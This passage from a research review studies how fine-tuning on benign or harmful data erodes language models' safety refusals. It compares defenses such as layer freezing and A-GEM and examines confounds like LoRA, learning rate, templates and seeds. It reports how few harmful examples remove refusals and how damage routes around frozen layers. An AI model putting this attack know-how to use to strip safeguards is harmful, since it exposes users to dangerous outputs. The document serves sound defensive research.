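| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0–2% |

With five harmful examples, the freeze preserved most refusals while the model still learned its task. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the network, a control that many studies of defenses lack, did almost nothing (last column), so the choice of layers mattered and not just the number of trainable weights. The freeze could protect a customer whose data accidentally include a few harmful examples.

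With more harmful examples, freezing no longer preserved refusals. When all 100 examples were harmful, none of six models refused more than 4% of requests with its chosen layers frozen. Freezing still reduced harmful answers, though. Across the six models, it raised the share of answers that were neither refusals nor harmful from 7% to 30%. These answers often repeated the request and remarked that it was illegal or unethical.

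The damage had moved above the frozen layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, this freeze shifted the recovery depth, where patching begins to restore refusals, from layer 15 to about layer 27. Freezing only layers 0 to 5 left it at layer 15, while freezing layers 0 to 23 moved it to about layer 30. In the five other models, the recovery depth ended up two to nine layers above the frozen part. The weight matrices that remained trainable also changed more, on average up to about 1.6 times as much as in an unrestricted attack.

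This is direct evidence that harmful training can reach the same result by another route. It also weakens the argument that benign data damage the middle layers and harmful data damage something else. One could draw that conclusion from tests of SPPFT, an earlier defense that freezes a band of middle layers. SPPFT largely preserved refusals in its published tests, which used ordinary instruction data or data with a hidden trigger. But when Lee and colleagues froze the published layers in four models and trained the rest on 100 explicit harmful examples, the models refused at most 19% of requests, and freezing those layers gave no clear advantage over freezing an equal number of others. This difference could also arise if benign data do the same initial damage as harmful data but don't push the model to work around frozen layers.

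### Which differences are real?

The table compares results without and with each defense. Percentages are harmful compliance rates unless the row says otherwise. "Deepened safety training" refers to the version by Qi and colleagues, which trains the model to recover when its answer opens harmfully.

| Defense | Benign data | Adversarial data | Likely reason for any difference |
|---|---|---|---|
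| Representation Noising | Alpaca: 1.68 → 2.13 out of 5 | Identity-shifting: 4.2 → 3.4 out of 5 | Test requests unlike the defense's training data |
| Deepened safety training | Samsum: 23.4% → 2.1% | Explicit harmful: 88.9% → 55.2% | Possibly dose |
| Token-weighted training | Samsum: 23.4% → 3.2% | Explicit harmful: 88.9% → 4.6% | No clear difference |
| RefusalGuard | GSM8K: 36.0% → 3.5% | Explicit harmful: 70.5% → 0.9% | Possibly length of training |
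| AsFT | News topics: 2.4% → 1.6% | 20% harmful: 46.8% → 6.0% | Clean data did almost no damage |
| DER | GSM8K: 66.0% → 0.5% | 10% harmful: 76.7% → 2.3% | Little difference |
| LwF | GSM8K: 66.0% → 2.7% | 20% harmful: 83.3% → 55.6% | Dose, since it held at 10% |
| A-GEM | GSM8K: 66.0% → 0.9% | 10% harmful: 76.7% → 16.6% | Conflict between harmful data and safety |
| Layer freezing | Not tested by Lee and colleagues | Refusals mostly kept with 5 harmful examples, lost with 100 | Dose |

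Only the A-GEM result looks like a real difference between kinds of data. Even there, one run may have weakened safety more than the other despite similar compliance without a defense, because the rate cannot rise much further once a model answers most harmful requests. On movie reviews, where clean data left compliance at 6.2%, replacing a tenth of the examples with harmful ones raised it to 78.3%. The harmful examples in the math runs were probably just as powerful, but the math data had already caused most of the visible rise in compliance.

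The result is also consistent with a single mechanism that acts more persistently when the data are harmful. A-GEM removes the part of each update that opposes safety. That part may account for all the damage from benign data, while harmful data continue to cause more. Testing A-GEM on harmless examples that push strongly toward compliance, such as the Alpaca examples that He and colleagues selected by gradient, could check this explanation. If A-GEM failed on those too, the difference would lie in how consistently the data reward compliance, not in whether their content is harmful.

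## Could the differences come from how the experiments were run?

Dose could explain most of the apparent differences between benign and adversarial data in the tests of defenses. Similar problems affect the comparisons of probes, refusal openings and weights, because few researchers have trained one model on both kinds of data with the same settings. Switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA, for example, lowered harmful compliance by 73 points in one pair of runs on the same 100 Alpaca examples. That is more than the gap between training on Alpaca and training on 100 explicit harmful examples in the Llama-2 experiments by Qi and colleagues.

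### LoRA, full fine-tuning and sharpness-aware training

The 73-point difference comes from Guo and colleagues, who fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca using either full fine-tuning, LoRA, or ASAM, a form of sharpness-aware training. At each step, ASAM shifts the weights slightly in a direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. Training then tends to settle where small changes to the weights raise the loss only a little. Before fine-tuning, harmful compliance was 6.2% for Llama and 7.3% for Qwen.

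| Model | Alpaca examples | Full fine-tuning | ASAM | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 75.4% | 63.3% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5,000 | 71.2% | 68.5% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 63.6% | 32.7% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5,000 | 57.9% | 60.3% | 9.1% |

With 5,000 examples, ASAM no longer protected either model, and LoRA's protection had weakened considerably in Llama. ASAM still helped the versions with about 10,000 extra safety examples, cutting harmful compliance from 67.6% to 49.4% in Llama and from 57.6% to 34.2% in Qwen. Guo and colleagues conclude that both methods limit early damage near the output but cannot stop damage from accumulating over a longer run.

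Their runs also differed in other settings. On 100 examples, LoRA used about 20 updates, full fine-tuning 25 and ASAM 50, and LoRA's learning rate was four times that of the others. Cao and colleagues matched LoRA and full fine-tuning more closely, using 200 updates and batches of eight for both. After training on Alpaca, Llama-3.1-8B's average harmful compliance was 47% with LoRA and 79% with full fine-tuning, and Qwen3-8B's was 26% and 47%. The learning rates still differed, as they usually do between these methods, but LoRA seems to moderately slow the loss of safety from benign fine-tuning. This may not hold for every model, since Qi and colleagues found somewhat more damage with LoRA (25.2%) than with full fine-tuning (16.1%) when they trained Llama-2 on Alpaca.

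By contrast, when Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 explicitly harmful examples, the model refused none of the AdvBench requests with either method. A safety classifier rated at least 93% of its answers unsafe in both cases. With LoRA, even five harmful examples, or about six updates, left the model refusing at most 5% of requests.

The fine-tuning method can change what a comparison appears to show. With full fine-tuning, 100 Alpaca examples do damage of the same order as 100 harmful ones. With LoRA, the Alpaca examples do almost no damage, while five harmful examples are enough to destroy refusals. The two research groups used different test requests and scoring, but the LoRA gap is far too large for those differences to explain. Harmful content clearly speeds up the damage, but the faster loss of refusals could still involve the same internal change as benign fine-tuning.

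### Learning rate and batch size

Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca for one epoch with eight combinations of learning rate and batch size. The share of answers with the top harmfulness score ranged from 15.8% to 46.4%. At the lower learning rate, reducing the batch size from 128 to 16 raised the share only from 16.1% to 23.6%, although the model made about eight times as many updates. Then also increasing the learning rate two and a half times raised it further, to 46.4%. The size of each update mattered more than the number of updates. Longer training did not raise the share much either. It was 16.7% after three epochs and 13.0% after five.

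Guan and colleagues found a similar dependence on training settings with their selected Dolly examples. Harmfulness reached a plateau at learning rates above 5 × 10⁻⁵, peaked at 50 to 100 examples, and tended to be highest with batches of 10 to 20. Guo and colleagues used 100 examples, batches of 20 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning, so their benign runs were close to the most damaging settings in Guan and colleagues' study. These settings are reasonable for studying the failure, but they exaggerate how much damage ordinary users should expect.

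*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) argues that much of the reported damage from benign data comes from poor optimization. Adjusting the training settings for Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B kept harmful compliance below 5%, compared with the 16% reported earlier. The paper also proposes keeping a moving average of the weights during training to smooth out abrupt changes.

But a user who adjusts the learning rate only for task accuracy could easily end up with a less safe model. In *DataRx* (2026), the higher of two learning rates gave better accuracy on most of the fine-tuning tasks. *DataRx* suggests that earlier studies underestimated the risk of narrow task data because they combined low learning rates with models that already had strong refusals.

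In the warm-up experiment on Llama-2, careful training settings prevented benign erosion but not adversarial erosion. This could reflect a difference in mechanism, but it could also reflect a difference in strength, since gentler training may make a weak push toward compliance too small to detect while a strong one still has a visible effect. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to train on both kinds of data across the same range of learning rates and compare the resulting models at equal compliance.

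### The template used in the test

Whether a fine-tuned model complies with harmful requests can also depend on the template, the text placed around each request. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7b-chat on GSM8K math problems using a template that put Alpaca's standard instruction text inside Llama's chat format. They then tested the model on DirectHarm4 with three templates, averaging the results over three training seeds.

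| Test template | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca text inside the chat format (same as in training) | 4.75% | 46.42% |
| Plain chat format | 2.75% | 8.08% |
| Chat format with a safety prompt | 0.00% | 1.00% |

The fine-tuned weights were identical in all three tests, which means the model kept much of its safety behavior and the training template suppressed it. Harmful compliance was 38 points lower with the plain chat format than with the training template. The plain format contains no safety prompt, so a safety prompt does not fully explain the model's safer behavior.

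Lyu and colleagues recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one when the model is in use. Training with the safety prompt made the prompt less effective. Harmful compliance was 18.08% when the prompt was used in both training and testing, but 1.08% when it was added only for testing. With the prompt added only for testing, the model still solved 30.0% of the math problems, compared with 33.4% in the plain format.

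Qi and colleagues used the Alpaca template for both training and testing, which may have made ordinary data look more damaging than it would be in a plain chat. When Lyu and colleagues trained and tested with the plain format, harmful compliance was only 11.0%. Templates may also partly explain why studies disagree on whether GSM8K weakens refusals, since Cao and colleagues used each model's own chat format and mostly saw no damage.

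Lyu and colleagues did not test adversarial data. Leong and colleagues report that leaving out the system prompts hardly changed the harmfulness of either attacked model, which suggests that adversarial damage depends less on format. However, both models were much more harmful overall than the math-trained one. A fair comparison would test equally compliant models with both the training template and an unfamiliar one.

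### Dose and severity

The number of training examples is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning a model received, because researchers repeat small datasets many times. The number of updates is a better measure, although updates also vary in size.

| Study | Model and data | Updates | Harmful answers afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leong and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, 10 explicit harmful or identity-shifting examples | 5 | About 75% with the top harmfulness score |
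| Lee and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, 100 explicit harmful examples, LoRA | 75 | At least 93% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, 100 Alpaca examples, full fine-tuning | 25 | 75.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, 5,000 Alpaca examples, full fine-tuning | 1,250 | 71.2% |
| Cao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, 1,600 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 200 | 34–59% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, about 50,000 Alpaca examples, full fine-tuning | About 390 | 16.1% |

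As the patching results for Llama showed, the amount of harmful data alone can shift an internal measurement. The shift was larger in Qwen2.5-14B, where Lee and colleagues could restore refusals from 38% of the way through the network after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, but only from 68% after fine-tuning on 25.

Differences in severity, meaning how many harmful requests the model now answers, can also look like differences in mechanism. Suppose a probe's separation starts at 1 and falls by 0.08 for every ten-point rise in harmful compliance, whatever the training data. A benign run that raises compliance by 40 points would leave a separation of 0.68, and a harmful run that raises it by 95 points would leave 0.24. Both results fit the same relationship, but the lower separation could be mistaken for a deeper kind of damage. The models being compared therefore need equal harmful compliance.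 They also need the same starting checkpoint, because the relationship between separation and compliance differs from model to model.

The relationship is also nonlinear in real models. In Cao and colleagues' versions of Llama-3.1-8B with weakened refusals, separation at the template token was 0.34 or less even where harmful compliance was only 34%, and was still 0.25 at 84%. After that early drop, the probe can barely distinguish moderate from severe damage, so the most informative comparisons would involve models that still refuse most harmful requests.

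Ideally, the checkpoints being compared should match in both compliance and number of updates. In Cao and colleagues' runs, the internal separation fell faster than compliance rose. A rapid attack and a slow benign run could therefore reach the same compliance rate with different amounts of internal change, just because one had trained for longer.

### General loss of ability

Some benign fine-tuning badly damages a model's general knowledge as well as its refusals. In Guo and colleagues' full fine-tuning runs, Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score fell from 68.64% to 55.01% after 100 Alpaca examples and to 27.97%, little better than guessing, after 5,000. A model that has lost this much knowledge may have stopped refusing harmful requests as part of the same general decline.

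But general damage does not explain all of the lost safety. When the number of examples rose from 100 to 5,000, Llama lost another 27 points on MMLU, but its harmful compliance fell slightly. With LoRA, 5,000 examples raised harmful compliance to 44.8% and lowered the MMLU score by only about three points. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples raised Qwen2.5-7B's harmful compliance by 56 points and lowered its MMLU score by less than five, so refusals can evidently fail while most of a model's knowledge survives.

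The greater concern is that the studies of model internals examined models with different amounts of general damage. Guo and colleagues' logit-lens, patching and curvature measurements for Alpaca all come from a model that was fully fine-tuned with about 10,000 extra safety examples, and whose MMLU score had fallen from 63.1% to 47.2%. Lee and colleagues made their main measurements on models trained with LoRA adapters in the attention modules. Part of the apparent difference between benign and harmful data may therefore come from how heavily each network was altered.

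Domingues and colleagues flag a result as possibly confounded when misalignment rises and abilities fall by more than five percentage points. Guo and colleagues used different ability tests, but by this standard their Llama result from full fine-tuning on 100 examples would be flagged, while their LoRA results would not.

### Seeds and judges

Two fine-tuning runs with identical settings can differ because the random seed changes the order of the examples or the starting values of the LoRA matrices. In Cao and colleagues' LoRA runs, harmful compliance varied by a median of 5 points across the three seeds for a given model and dataset, and by as much as 26. Full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B on Dolly produced a wider range, with rates of 53.5%, 68.8% and 84.4%. The separation at the template token was almost the same in those three models (0.23 to 0.25), so seeds can affect behavior much more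 than they affect this internal measure.

The three LoRA runs of Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca had rates of 34.4%, 47.2% and 59.0%, a standard deviation of about 12 points. If two training conditions both vary this much, the standard error of the difference between them, with n runs of each, is

12 × √(2/n).

The typical difference between two conditions due to chance alone is 17 points with one run per condition, 10 with three and about 5 with ten, so a 20-point difference between two single runs could easily be due to chance. Yet *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) observes that researchers usually run each experiment once, with fixed settings, because of the computing cost. The studies also disagree about basic effects. Qi and colleagues found slightly less harm after more epochs, while Lyu and colleagues found more.

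The choice of scorer adds another source of error. Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 answers to harmful requests with both a search for refusal phrases and the classifier Llama Guard. The two methods gave different results for 9,653 answers (10.6%). In 92% of these, the answer contained no standard refusal phrase but Llama Guard labeled it safe. For example, when asked to teach people cyberbullying, one model with frozen layers replied that it is best to be respectful and kind online.

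How often scorers disagree can also depend on how a model was trained. Cao and colleagues used two judge models, which almost always agreed about the LoRA models but agreed in only 93.3% of cases about the fully fine-tuned ones, whose answers were less fluent. For one fully fine-tuned version of Llama, the compliance rate was 79.9% according to one judge and 73.3% according to the other.

The test requests can matter even more than the scorer. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the original Llama-3.1-8B answered 6.2% of Qi and colleagues' harmful requests but about 55% of those in StrongREJECT, another public collection. Models that match on one set may therefore differ on another, so an experiment that compares matched models should check the match on requests that it did not use to select them.

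### A matched experiment

An experiment could control most of these factors by fine-tuning copies of one aligned model on benign, identity-shifting and explicitly harmful data. Each copy would have to reach the same level of harmful compliance after the same number of updates, which is difficult to arrange because harmful examples raise compliance so quickly. One solution is to dilute each dataset with harmless requests and the aligned model's own answers to them. Training on those answers should change the model very little, so researchers could adjust the share of original examples in each dataset until the copies matched on both measures.

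| Part of the experiment | Proposed setting |
|---|---|
| Starting model | The same aligned checkpoint for every group |
| Training method | LoRA for all groups, then full fine-tuning for all groups |
| Updates | 200, with the same batch size and learning rate within each method |
| Benign data | Random instructions in one group, harmless examples selected for damage in another |
| Adversarial data | Identity-shifting examples in one group, explicit harmful examples in another |
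| Answer format | Similar lengths, layouts and openings in every group |
| Matching | About 30% harmful compliance, checked on a second set of requests |
| General ability | Similar scores on knowledge tests and on harmless requests |
| Testing | Two prompt templates and two judges |
| Repetition | Ten seeds per group |

The second benign group compensates for the selection of adversarial examples. Identity-shifting answers also contain a fixed self-introduction. To separate its effect from that of the obedient identity, the other groups' answers could include a neutral introduction of the same length. A target of 30% is realistic for Llama-3.1-8B, because all of Cao and colleagues' LoRA runs on instruction-style data reached at least 34% after 200 updates.

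The researchers would then make four kinds of measurement on the matched models. The next table gives the expected results if adversarial data remove more safety behavior, if all the data act through one mechanism, or if the mechanisms differ but not according to whether the data are benign or adversarial. The last column uses existing results for identity-shifting data as one example of the third case.

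| Measurement | Adversarial data remove more | One mechanism | Another division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe, at the request and template tokens | Less separation after both kinds of adversarial data | About equal in all groups | Identity-shifting models keep the most separation; benign and explicit harmful models are similar |
| Supplied refusal opening | Benign models complete more refusals than either adversarial group | Equal completion rates | Identity-shifting models do worst |
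| Retraining on refusals | Both adversarial groups need more updates | Equal numbers of updates | Cost varies, but not between benign and adversarial data as such |
| Persona features and answers to ordinary questions | No clear prediction from removal alone | Equally small changes | Changes follow the character that the training answers imply |

The retraining test also needs the control that earlier studies lacked, a comparable model that never had safety training. The persona results should count separately from the other three because a model can become broadly misaligned and still refuse most of the requests it refused before.

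Among studies of internal measurements, Leong and colleagues come closest to this design. They matched their two attacks on harmfulness, but they had no benign group and did not match the format of the answers. Among studies of persona effects, Domingues and colleagues come closest. Most of their benign controls used the same prompts, settings and seed as the harmful runs, but these controls hardly weakened the models' safety, so the two groups did not match in compliance.

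*Safety at One Shot* applied the same repair to models damaged by all three kinds of data, but those models differed widely in compliance before the repair. Huang and colleagues compared benign and harmful data at equal levels of safety, but measured only the models' answers, not their internal states.

The LoRA half of the experiment would take little computing time. Cao and colleagues needed about half an hour on one GPU to train a 30-billion-parameter model with LoRA, record its internal states and generate its answers. Ten seeds for each of the four groups would therefore take about 20 hours on the same GPU. Retraining, and some trial runs to find the right dilution, would add to that.
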